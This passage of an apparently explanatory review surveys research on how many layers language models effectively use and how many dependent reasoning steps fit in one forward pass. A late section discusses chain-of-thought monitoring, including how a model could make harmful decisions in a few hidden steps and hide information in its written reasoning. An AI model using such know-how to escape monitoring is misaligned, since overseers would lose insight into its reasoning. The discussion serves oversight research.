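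Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the updates made by later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet skipping a late layer changed the output probabilities, measured by ‖y − ȳ‖, about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers therefore matter to the output, but they work mostly independently of one another.

Csordás and colleagues describe this work as refining the prediction, but updates that stay nearly the same after a layer is deleted fit the ensemble view better. The measure records the size of the change but not its direction, so it can't show whether the strong responses in the first half come from refinement or from new features.

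If the 40 late layers worked independently, they would add only one or two steps to the longest chain of dependent computation, instead of up to 80, one per sublayer. The test can't establish that they are independent, because their updates are small. Leaving out an update 5% as long as the residual stream vector rotates the next layer's input by at most about 3 degrees, so even a layer that depends on that update might hardly respond. Skipping several late layers together would be a stronger test.

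To look for direct links between layers, Csordás and colleagues ran another version of the experiment in which they removed one layer's update from the input of each later layer without letting the resulting changes spread further. They found scattered pairs of layers, some far apart, in which the later layer depends directly on the earlier one, as we would expect from mechanisms such as induction heads.

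### Late layers have little effect on later tokens

Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a random position and measured the effect on the tokens after that position. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on these later tokens, apart from a few near the top. Second-half layers also affected later predictions much less than first-half layers did.

The architecture partly explains this, because a layer's output at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. But a layer just above the middle of Llama 3.1 70B has nearly 40 layers above it that could use its output, so the architecture does not explain why the effect drops there.

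The finding matters for reasoning because if a model computes an intermediate result in the second half of its layers, the computation at later tokens can use that result mainly through the token the model outputs.

At about the same depth, the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one begins to fall, and the lens's top five tokens increasingly match the final top five. The lens can be inaccurate at early layers, but the skipping experiments don't depend on it. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B showed the same difference between its two halves.

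Qwen 3 32B again differed. Its early layers seemed to process each token mostly independently. The model started to combine information from earlier tokens at around layer 40 of 64, and most of this happened in a single layer.

### Does a larger model use its extra layers differently?

Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map f to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's, and measured the relative error:

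‖h(14B) − f(h(1.5B))‖ / ‖h(14B)‖

The comparison used 1,344 maps and took 80 GPU-days. Layers at the same relative depth in the two models matched best, so the middle of one corresponded to the middle of the other. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

The evidence doesn't fully support this inference, because the best match shows only which layers are most alike, not whether the larger model computes something extra. Even if a tenth of the squared length of the larger model's residual stream were absent from the smaller model, the relative error could be as low as 0.32 and the best matches could still lie at equal depth. Csordás and colleagues also caution that the result rests on one pair of models.

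Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the transition between the two halves in Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. They defined effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine between update and stream turns from negative to positive
- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3

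The table shows their results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, with the share of total depth in brackets:

| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
| 7B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
| 14B | 48 | 32 (69%) | 41 (88%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (73%) | 58 (92%) | 60 (95%) |

The share stays roughly constant as models grow under the cosine definition and rises slightly under the other two. But the share varies more between definitions for a single model than it does between models, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the KL definition gave layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on two other sets of problems.

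They also tested versions of these models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write long chains of thought. The transition came no later in these versions. They conclude that the improved reasoning comes from writing more steps, not from deeper computation for each token.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model could save its late layers for hard problems. To test this, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect eₗ on later tokens:

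d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from first to last, the score is 2. If the effects were 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a harder problem, the score would rise to 3.

They computed the score for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and for MQuAKE questions that require different numbers of facts in sequence. They used 20 random examples for each level or number of facts. The score did not increase with difficulty in any of the Llama or Qwen models they tested.

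Another test replaced one token's stream at a given layer with an average stream, to find how deep into the model the original still mattered. In an arithmetic problem, Llama's answer depended on the numbers for every step until about the middle of the model. If Llama had worked through the steps in sequence, the numbers for later steps should have still mattered in deeper layers.

These tests have gaps. If a hard problem doubled the effect of every layer, the depth score would stay the same. A hard MATH problem may also need a longer written solution without making any single token harder to predict.

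In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem by asking for one-word answers. They gave models short stories about a family and asked how two people linked by a chain of two to ten relations were related. In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit lens showed correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

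They also swapped residual streams between versions of a story that differed in one relation, to trace when information moved from one token to another. In longer stories, the information generally left the original token at an earlier layer, so the models used more layers for longer chains partly by starting earlier. This earlier start would not raise the depth score and might lower it, because early layers would get more weight.

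Curth and colleagues call their evidence for adaptive depth in these pretrained models limited. They used 100 stories for each chain length and at most 30 for the exchanges. The pattern was clearer after they retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on such stories, but the retrained models lost their general language ability.

Hu and colleagues found no overall effect of difficulty when they compared HellaSwag, a test of everyday text comprehension, with GSM8K (school mathematics) and AIME 2024 (competition mathematics). But in their figures for all six of the 14B and 32B models, the cosine turned positive three to five layers later on at least one of the mathematics sets than on HellaSwag. This delay could reflect difficulty, but it was not consistently longer on AIME 2024 than on GSM8K, so it may instead come from the type of text.

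### Can training change how much depth a model uses?

Csordás and colleagues trained small models (244 million parameters) from scratch on arithmetic from the DeepMind Math dataset to find out why large models seem to use a fixed depth. They compared ordinary transformers with MoEUT, which reuses the same layers at several depths. They trained some models to predict both the question and the answer, and others to predict only the answer.

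They suspected that predicting the question wastes capacity, because its numbers are random and a model can at best spread its probability correctly over the possible digits. When they again replaced streams with averages, they found that models that did not have to predict the question used more of their layers on the answer, which supported this idea. MoEUT used more layers even when it had to predict the question.

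All the models trained from scratch used later layers for later steps of a calculation, so the transformer architecture does not prevent this. Fine-tuning had much less effect. After 10,000 training steps on the same kind of arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B appeared to use more depth only on the last one or two tokens before the answer.

Using more layers did not guarantee better arithmetic, however. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, the models had these accuracies:

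| Model | Question and answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

When both designs had to predict the question, MoEUT used more of its depth but solved fewer of the long problems. Csordás and colleagues judged depth use from four examples, so the accuracies are much firmer evidence than the depth comparison.

### The same pattern in protein models

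*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the skipping and lens tests to protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. The tests covered 26 models from seven families, mostly on 40 random protein sequences.

Many of these protein models fill in hidden amino acids instead of predicting the next one, so they have no "later" tokens. Siji and colleagues therefore hid 15% of the sequence, skipped a layer at some positions, and measured the effect at the hidden positions where they had not skipped it. In most model families, skipping a late layer had little effect on the rest of the computation, and the difference between early and late layers was greater in larger models. Weak late layers therefore also occur in models trained on data other than human language and on tasks other than next-token prediction.

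The weak layers do not always come last. In ESM3, which takes both protein sequences and three-dimensional structures as input, the earliest layers had the weakest effects. Predictions of the effects of mutations hardly improved across roughly the first 60% of its depth, and in those layers the vectors for a protein's sequence closely resembled those for its structure. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers align the two kinds of input, and that most of the model's other computation happens later.

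### An effective depth below two

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports an effective depth of 1.47 for the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. This measure compares accumulated streams instead of counting working layers, so the result does not mean that the model could work with two layers.

They recorded the streams for 10,000 passages of text, averaged them over the tokens in each passage, and compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 if two layers arrange the passages in the same pattern, so that passages with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other. It is near 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together does not change its CKA with other layers.

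Write ρ(k) for the average CKA between layers k apart. In a model with L layers, the effective depth is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L)·ρ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1.

This equals 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself, where CKA is 1. D is L if all the streams are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike.

In a residual network, the streams can't be unrelated, because each contains all the earlier updates. Suppose the updates are equally strong and completely unrelated to each other. The stream after layer j then shares i of its j updates with the stream after an earlier layer i, and their CKA is i/j. With three layers, the similarities between different layers are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. Together with the three self-similarities, the average over all nine ordered pairs is 2/3, so D is 1.5. For L layers, the result is

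D = 2L/(L + 1)

which is always below 2. It is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.98 for 80. Even a model in which every layer contributed something entirely new would have an effective depth below 2, so a low value does not show that layers are idle.

Fifteen of the 16 language models that Gahtan and colleagues tested fell below even this reference, by 21–44%. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it once they gave all tokens equal length before averaging. Similarity between the updates largely explained the gap. Differences in update size did not explain it, nor did the embedding that stays in the stream from the start.

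These similar updates can point in different directions, because CKA ignores rotation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average CKA between neighbouring updates was 0.81, yet Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring updates in Llama 3 tend to point in slightly opposite directions. If one layer's update is the previous layer's update with the same rotation applied for every passage, their CKA is 1, even if the two updates are always at right angles.

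Untrained models with random weights had nearly the same effective depth D as trained ones, with a difference of at most 1.8% of the number of layers. So D depends mostly on the residual design and is a poor measure of how much of its depth a model has learned to use.

A low share doesn't indicate a weak model either. Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower D/L had higher MMLU scores, probably because they were also larger and mostly deeper. Gahtan and colleagues trained a small 12-layer model with weakened skip connections. Only severe weakening raised D substantially, and the model then learned only how common each character is.

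### Why the numbers can't be compared

Researchers use "effective depth" and related terms for quantities with different units:

| Measure | What the number is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural depth, in *The Effective Depth Paradox* | A depth calculated from the network's wiring alone | 18.0 for a 34-layer image network |
| Gradient path length, Veit and colleagues | Number of blocks on the paths that carry most of the training gradient | 5–17 of 54 blocks |
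| Depth score, Csordás and colleagues | Average layer number, weighted by effect on later tokens | No rise with difficulty |
| Transition layer, Hu and colleagues | Position where the cosine or the lens prediction crosses a threshold | Layer 46, 58 or 60 of 64 |
| Useful layers, Muhtar and colleagues | Number of layers that a linear approximation can't replace without raising the loss by more than 10% | 18 of 32 |
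| Effective depth D, Gahtan and colleagues | 1 divided by the average similarity of the accumulated streams | 1.47 for 32 layers |

Suppose a model has ten layers, each of which responds only to the original input and adds a contribution that is equal in size to the others but unrelated to them. The model's effective depth could be 10 by Muhtar and colleagues' measure, which counts useful layers. It would be about 1.8 by Gahtan and colleagues' D, and 1 by the length of the longest gradient path, since no path would go through more than one layer.

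These measures also do not give the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Layer 46 in Hu and colleagues' table is where a cosine changes sign, which does not mean that the model performs 46 steps in sequence or that the 18 layers after it do nothing.

### Are the late layers wasted?

Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful for a model to use half its layers to match a probability distribution. They argue that only the few most probable tokens matter in most practical applications, so the late layers would be better used to combine intermediate results into more complex ones. *DepthBench* (2026) makes the related point that pre-norm makes very deep models trainable but doesn't guarantee that they use the extra layers for deeper computation.

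But training rewards a model for getting the whole distribution right, and the less probable tokens can matter in use too. Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer by sampling from its predictions, and at each token gives 1% of its probability to words that would ruin the answer. It avoids all of them only 13% of the time. If late layers reduce that 1% to 0.1%, it avoids them 82% of the time, even though the most probable token never changes. (A model that always chose the most probable token would gain nothing.)

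Late layers can also choose the answer, not just adjust small probabilities. Gupta and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, Pythia 6.9B usually brings the valid options, such as A to D, to the top of its ranking in the first half of its layers and chooses between them in the second, supposedly redundant half. They tested this by copying the residual stream from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into the model while it answered a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the stream at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late one.

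Pruning experiments also suggest that the value of late layers depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that early layers matter most for retrieval and for predicting given text, while middle and late layers are essential for reasoning and for generating text. These results also varied with the model and the scoring method.

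Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models performed better among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after accounting for the width of the residual stream and of the MLPs. Extra layers can help without lengthening the chain of computation, as in the averaging that Liu and colleagues propose, though with diminishing returns. If the error from limited depth is proportional to 1/depth, going from 20 to 40 layers removes twice as much error as going from 40 to 80.

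So the late layers are not wasted, in the sense that a model would do worse without them. Deleting them can't show whether they use computation efficiently, because it doesn't show what the same computation could achieve elsewhere. The depth-grown models of Kapl and colleagues are more informative. Most of them had higher depth scores than ordinary models with the same architecture, so ordinary training does not use late layers as fully as the architecture allows. Showing that greater use of late layers is also better would require training both kinds of model with the same amount of computation and testing them on problems that need several dependent steps.

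## How many dependent reasoning steps fit in one forward pass?

To count dependent steps directly, researchers ask questions that a model can only answer by recalling facts in a fixed order. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model must recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 before it can recall that element 86 is radon. Researchers call each recall a hop and the intermediate result, here 86, the bridge.

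Suppose a model has computed "86" by layer 20, at the word "died". The second recall then has to happen above layer 20, even at a later token, because each attention layer reads earlier tokens' residual streams only at its own depth. For every layer to be able to use the number, the model has to write "86" before answering.

### Layers set only an upper limit

A model's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Circuit depth is the same length measured over only the components that produce one behaviour. In a model with 80 layers of two sublayers each, both are at most 160 sublayers per forward pass and can be far smaller. If an attention sublayer and two MLPs in sequence recalled "86", and three more sublayers in sequence used that to recall "radon", the circuit depth of that answer would be 6.

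*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures depth in elementary operations rather than layers, because it's unclear what should count as a layer. An operation can combine only two numbers at a time, so adding four numbers takes two rounds, one to add each pair and one to add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. By this measure, the depth is at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. For Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the upper bound is 6,206, or about 183 operations per layer.

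The true depth could be lower, since the definition asks for the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, and finding that circuit is probably intractable. For example, if 100 layers all responded only to the original input, they could run side by side, and adding up their outputs would take seven rounds. (Complexity theorists use "circuit depth" for this minimum over a whole function, not for the parts of a model behind one behaviour.)

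Brown-Cohen and colleagues focus on opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as a written token. In a standard transformer, this depth grows in proportion to the number of layers and hardly at all with the length of the text. For Gemma 3 27B, doubling the length of the text raises the upper limit on this depth by only 20 operations.

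### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Some problems need more layers as the input grows. One is graph connectivity, which means determining whether the links among a set of points form a route from one given point to another. Much multi-step reasoning has this form, with each link standing for one inference. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) explain in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, under common conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for graphs of every size.

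They prove that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points. The transformer in their proof doubles the length of route it can find in every round, instead of following a route one link at a time. The first round finds all pairs of points joined by at most two links. The second combines these to find all pairs joined by at most four, and so on, so a route of 100 links takes seven rounds. Each round uses two layers, and the rest of the procedure uses 18, so n points require 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. That makes 32 layers enough for 128 points, and 80 layers enough for 2.1 billion.

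These figures are weak evidence of what an 80-layer language model can do. The construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion points. It also sometimes attends to later tokens, which today's language models usually can't do. And the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on a different task, tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, and recorded the longest series each model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers. On their fitted line, going from 12 to 24 layers extends the length from about 55 rearrangements to about 310. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model from 512 to 1,024 extends it only from 23 to 30. So transformers can learn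 to use their depth for long dependent computations when the training task requires it.

In both of these tasks, the prompt contains all the links, so a model can join links 3 and 4 before computing whether links 1 and 2 lead there. This shortcut is harder in the Tesla question because the fact about radon is stored in the weights, and the model can't retrieve it without first computing "86", unless it recalls many elements in advance and selects one later.

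### Written steps as added depth

In chain of thought, each token adds another forward pass, so a model with 160 sublayers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 160,000 sublayers in sequence. But each token passes on very little of what the model has computed, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

A written step also computes less than an extra layer, which updates the streams of all the tokens at once. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer can't solve graph connectivity for every input size if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but that growing the number of layers at the same rate is enough.

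Filler tokens, such as a row of dots after the question, give the model more room for parallel work but add no serial depth. The model doesn't choose these tokens, so they carry no results back to the bottom layers.

### Early evidence for hidden hops

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for multi-hop reasoning inside LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge, the intermediate answer that links the song to the mother.

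"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" studies prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which require two hops: from the song to Stevie Wonder (the bridge), then from him to his mother. To test the first hop, the paper replaces "Superstition" with a song by someone else, such as "Thriller", and compares the two prompts with the logit lens. In later layers, the original prompt gives the first token of the bridge's name a higher score in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To test the second hop, the paper changes the residual stream to raise that score and checks whether the model's prediction moves closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It does in about 60% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance.

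Both tests succeeded together on about 40% of the prompts. Yang and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected from random guessing, but the first test succeeded on 70% of prompts and the second on 60%, so they would succeed together on about 42% even if they were unrelated. The overlap therefore adds little evidence that the hops form one chain. The second test is more informative because it changes the bridge and measures the effect, but its average success rate is only 10 points above chance.

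Results varied widely across the 52 types of question. For up to 23% of the types, evidence for both hops appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better at the first hop but not at the second.

### Excluding shortcuts

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took two steps. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly answer "the United States" just because it associates her with that country.

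Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed all questions whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 of roughly 100,000 questions. When scoring a model, they counted only questions for which it knew both facts, and excluded any it could answer with key information missing.

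GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the remaining questions correctly without writing out the bridge, and 92.8% with chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% without written steps. On a similar set of questions without these precautions, scores averaged about three times as high.

When the bridge was a country, GPT-4o scored 84.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%, but when it was a year, they scored 5.7% and 6.7%. The overall scores are low because years are the bridge in 96% of the questions. Both kinds of question need two recalls, so the number of steps can't explain the difference, and the low scores don't mean that two hops are too many for a forward pass. Yang and colleagues suspect that models more often learn facts about countries together or in combination.

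OLMo 7B gives cleaner evidence, because its training texts are public and their order is known. On 110 questions, the model knew both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage of training, and for 12 of these it had learned the separate facts first. No training passage contained both the starting point and the answer. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore make two hops, though it rarely does.

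### Bridges that arrive too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used Patchscopes to look for the layers where the hops happen. Patchscopes copies the residual stream at one token into another prompt and has the model describe it in words. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. John Lennon tended to appear at "Imagine" in early layers, and Yoko Ono at the final "is" in later ones.

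In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed despite having learned both facts. The later bridge leaves fewer layers for the second recall. This can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the six models tested, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

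Biran and colleagues then tried giving failing models more layers of processing by copying a token's stream from a later layer into the same token at an earlier layer and rerunning the layers in between. For up to 66% of the failures, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. That figure is a best case, since a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs and some successes may be due to luck. Still, many of these models contained the necessary knowledge, but it was not available at the depth where it was needed.

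### Where a fact is stored

Researchers have more control with invented facts, because they know exactly what the model has learned. When Mikita Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts, the models failed to combine two of them, but could combine one with a fact learned in pretraining.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, some of which also appeared in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had also been the second step in training questions. If it had seen the second fact only by itself, its accuracy stayed near chance, however long it trained.

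The bridge was usually present by layer 5. To check that the model used it, Zhang and colleagues replaced the stream at that layer with one from an unrelated fact that had the same bridge. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, whereas random noise there disrupted the answer. The upper layers therefore use an internal representation of the bridge, as we would expect if the second reasoning step depends on the first.

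When the model recalled a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output, a step that a single linear map could reproduce almost exactly. In the Tesla example, a model might have learned "element 86 is radon" only in its lower layers. The residual stream would already have passed those layers by the time the first recall produced "86", so the model couldn't look up the element.

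Zhang and colleagues tested two fixes separately. In one, they trained the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. In the other, they made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four. Both greatly improved accuracy on the questions the model had gotten wrong. Sharing weights worked without adding layers, so the original model had enough depth for two hops but lacked a copy of the fact in its upper layers.

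This may also explain the fine-tuning results. A common fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, so a model could store it at several depths. Fine-tuning on a few invented sentences might store a fact at only one depth. Nobody has shown that the language models in those experiments work this way.

### How many hops recent models manage

Ryan Greenblatt reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly. He designed the questions to make lucky guesses unlikely. If each hop after the first succeeded 60% of the time, we would expect 36% accuracy on three-hop questions, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 34%. Opus 4's accuracy fell by a much larger proportion between two hops and three.

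Adding filler tokens or repeating the question raised the scores. Neither adds serial depth, so the models must have made better use of the depth they had. When the question is repeated, every word of the second copy can draw on the whole question, so a model could start the first recall in lower layers or attempt it at several tokens at once.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, compared facts in a model's memory with facts in the prompt. They built chains of up to six real facts and used only chains whose separate facts the model knew. For the prompt version, they gave the people and things invented names and mixed in 16 misleading chains. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered with reasoning turned off:

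| Hops | Facts in memory only | Facts in the prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 4 | at most 12% | 81% for Kimi, the only figure given |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% |

The same models can thus answer two- and three-hop questions reliably when the facts are in the prompt, but often fail at two hops when they have to recall the facts. A shortage of layers doesn't easily explain this gap, and the storage problem that Zhang and colleagues found fits it better. Depth may still limit longer chains. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. Accuracy at four hops was 82% of accuracy at three, and this ratio fell to 72% for the fifth hop and 50% for the sixth. A model running out of layers would show such an accelerating decline, although longer questions could be harder for other reasons.

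When the prompt contained both the real names and the facts, the three models still answered 36–71% of six-hop questions. That is much better than with either alone, but it doesn't show that the models made six hops, because familiar names can also help them guess.

Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of links among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. The three models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time, and one three links away 12–24%. A random guess would be right roughly 15% of the time at two links and over 25% at three. By the formula for graph connectivity, 32 layers could handle a graph this size. The comparison is loose, because the models didn't have the millions of blank tokens that the formula assumes, and finding an exact distance is harder than finding any route. Still, the models'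 failure at only two links suggests that they hadn't learned a suitable procedure, rather than that they had too few layers.

Even a model with enough layers to answer a two-hop question may need a lot of training before it can. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models read the birth years of three people, and then read that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. They then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. After training on a trillion tokens, no model with 8 billion parameters reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Models of that size typically have around 32 layers, far more than two lookups should need.

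### Why more hops need not mean deeper computation

Some individual answers clearly depend on an intermediate step, as replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. This is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that Llama and Qwen models used no more of their depth, on average, for questions with more hops.

The tests used different models, and Greenblatt's results suggest that models differ greatly in how many hops they can manage. Csordás and colleagues also averaged over 20 questions for each number of hops. If a model works through only a few of the questions step by step and guesses the rest, longer chains in those few will barely change the average. Curth and colleagues did find that some larger models needed more layers for longer chains.

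Many multi-hop questions may not need several hops. Yang and colleagues found that for 85% of the two-hop questions in an earlier collection about celebrities, the starting point and the answer appeared together in a public training corpus. A model that has memorized such a pair can recall the answer in one step.

Models may also recall several facts in parallel. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, the question set that Csordás and colleagues also used. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, Patchscopes decoded the final answer at the last token by layer 4.2 on average, but decoded the first bridge (the answer to the first hop) at the question's subject only at layer 5.6. If the model solved each hop in turn, the bridges should appear before the final answer. This reversed order was absent on two-hop questions and became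 more pronounced as the number of hops increased.

One hypothesis is that shallow layers recall many loosely related facts at different tokens, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. If a question ends by asking for a capital, for example, early layers could recall several capitals before the model has identified the country. Later hops would then only need to select among such candidates, so a four-hop question might need little more depth than a two-hop one.

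This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't filter out shortcuts as strictly as Yang and colleagues did, so the early answers might also be memorized associations or guesses from the wording of the question. Even if Patchscopes can read an answer at layer 4, that doesn't mean the model's prediction is final by then. The average layers are also less clear for GPT-J. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at the last token at layer 9.5 on average, and the first bridge appeared at the subject at layer 5.4.

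Current evidence suggests that a forward pass can contain at least two dependent recalls, and probably three in the best models. Correct answers alone aren't enough to infer more, because they can also come from parallel recall or memorized pairs. The number of recalls also doesn't measure depth, since one recall may take many sublayers in sequence.

### Editing a model's knowledge

Short chains should make it easier to trace how a model reached an answer. A circuit with two recall steps has one intermediate result, which researchers can find and replace to see whether the answer changes. But if the model also recalls the answer directly, or retrieves several candidates in parallel, tracing that circuit explains only part of how it reached the answer.

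How a model reaches an answer affects how its knowledge can be corrected. If it works out who the mother of a song's singer is from two separate facts, correcting one of them also corrects the answer. Yang and colleagues point out that if the model instead recalls the combined fact, editing the separate facts will never be enough to correct it.

### Relying on written reasoning

The case for overseeing models by reading their chain of thought rests partly on limited serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that if a task requires a long enough chain of dependent steps, a transformer has to write some of them down. They give planning as an example because, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems have no shallow solution, so a model of limited depth should struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

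The hop experiments suggest that models combining recalled facts need to write their reasoning down after a few steps, but they don't establish a safe limit. A harmful decision might need only two or three steps, and new training could teach a model to use more of its depth. The architectural limit is safer to rely on but much looser, at thousands of elementary operations per token.

Other architectures could raise that limit considerably. A recurrent network passes results from token to token inside the model, so its opaque serial depth grows with the length of the text. A model that feeds its final internal state back into its first layer, without turning it into a token, can extend the chain of dependent reasoning steps with every pass.

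For some designs, opaque serial depth depends on which intermediate outputs count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Gemma 4 26B A4B with DiffusionGemma, a related model that revises a block of text over many rounds. The upper limit on DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times Gemma 4's if people can't interpret the intermediate versions of the text, but only 1.1 times if they can.

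Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose counting a step as readable if the model first learned to produce ordinary text, code, images or similar data at that point, and developers haven't added outputs with no ordinary meaning or changed the model to treat its outputs as another kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before training. By this measure, opaque serial depth has grown slowly in recent open-weight models, mostly in line with the number of layers. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation graphs of its current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth.

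The rule ignores ordinary later training, even if that training makes a model's written reasoning illegible. A model can therefore have a low opaque serial depth even when readers can learn very little from its chain of thought. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report depth only as a complement to direct tests of how well people can monitor the reasoning. They also want developers to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one, because the shallower model might pick up abilities it couldn't have developed itself, such as hiding information in its written reasoning.

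## Can some tokens be predicted with fewer layers than others?

A transformer normally runs all its layers for every token, even when the next word is obvious. If the layers refine an estimate of the next word, that estimate should settle early when the word is obvious, leaving the later layers little to correct. The model could then save computation by running only as many layers as each token needs.

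If a token's prediction settles in early layers, that would not by itself favour refinement over the ensemble view, because independent contributions can also give one token a decisive lead early on.

### When does a prediction settle?

Prediction depth is the layer from which a model's top prediction no longer changes. Suppose a lens gives the top tokens "the", "a", "Paris", "London", "Paris" and "Paris" after the six layers of a small model. "Paris" first appears at layer 3, but the prediction depth is 5.

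Belrose and colleagues took this measure from earlier work on image classifiers and applied it to Pythia 12B with the tuned lens. To test whether the measure reflects difficulty, they compared it with the point in training when the model's answer to a question stopped changing. Answers that settled late in training also tended to settle at later layers. The rank correlation was positive on all 11 sets of questions they report, from 0.16 to 0.66.

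However, both measures record when an answer stops changing, not when it becomes correct. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions with four options, the model answered 21.4% correctly, which is no better than guessing, yet the correlation was 0.50. If the model had a fixed preference for one option, its answer could settle early by both measures even when the question was hard.

Prediction depth also varies with the type of word. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranks the model's final choice first. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, the average was around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In three-token facts such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers. In Pythia, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third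 around layer 12.

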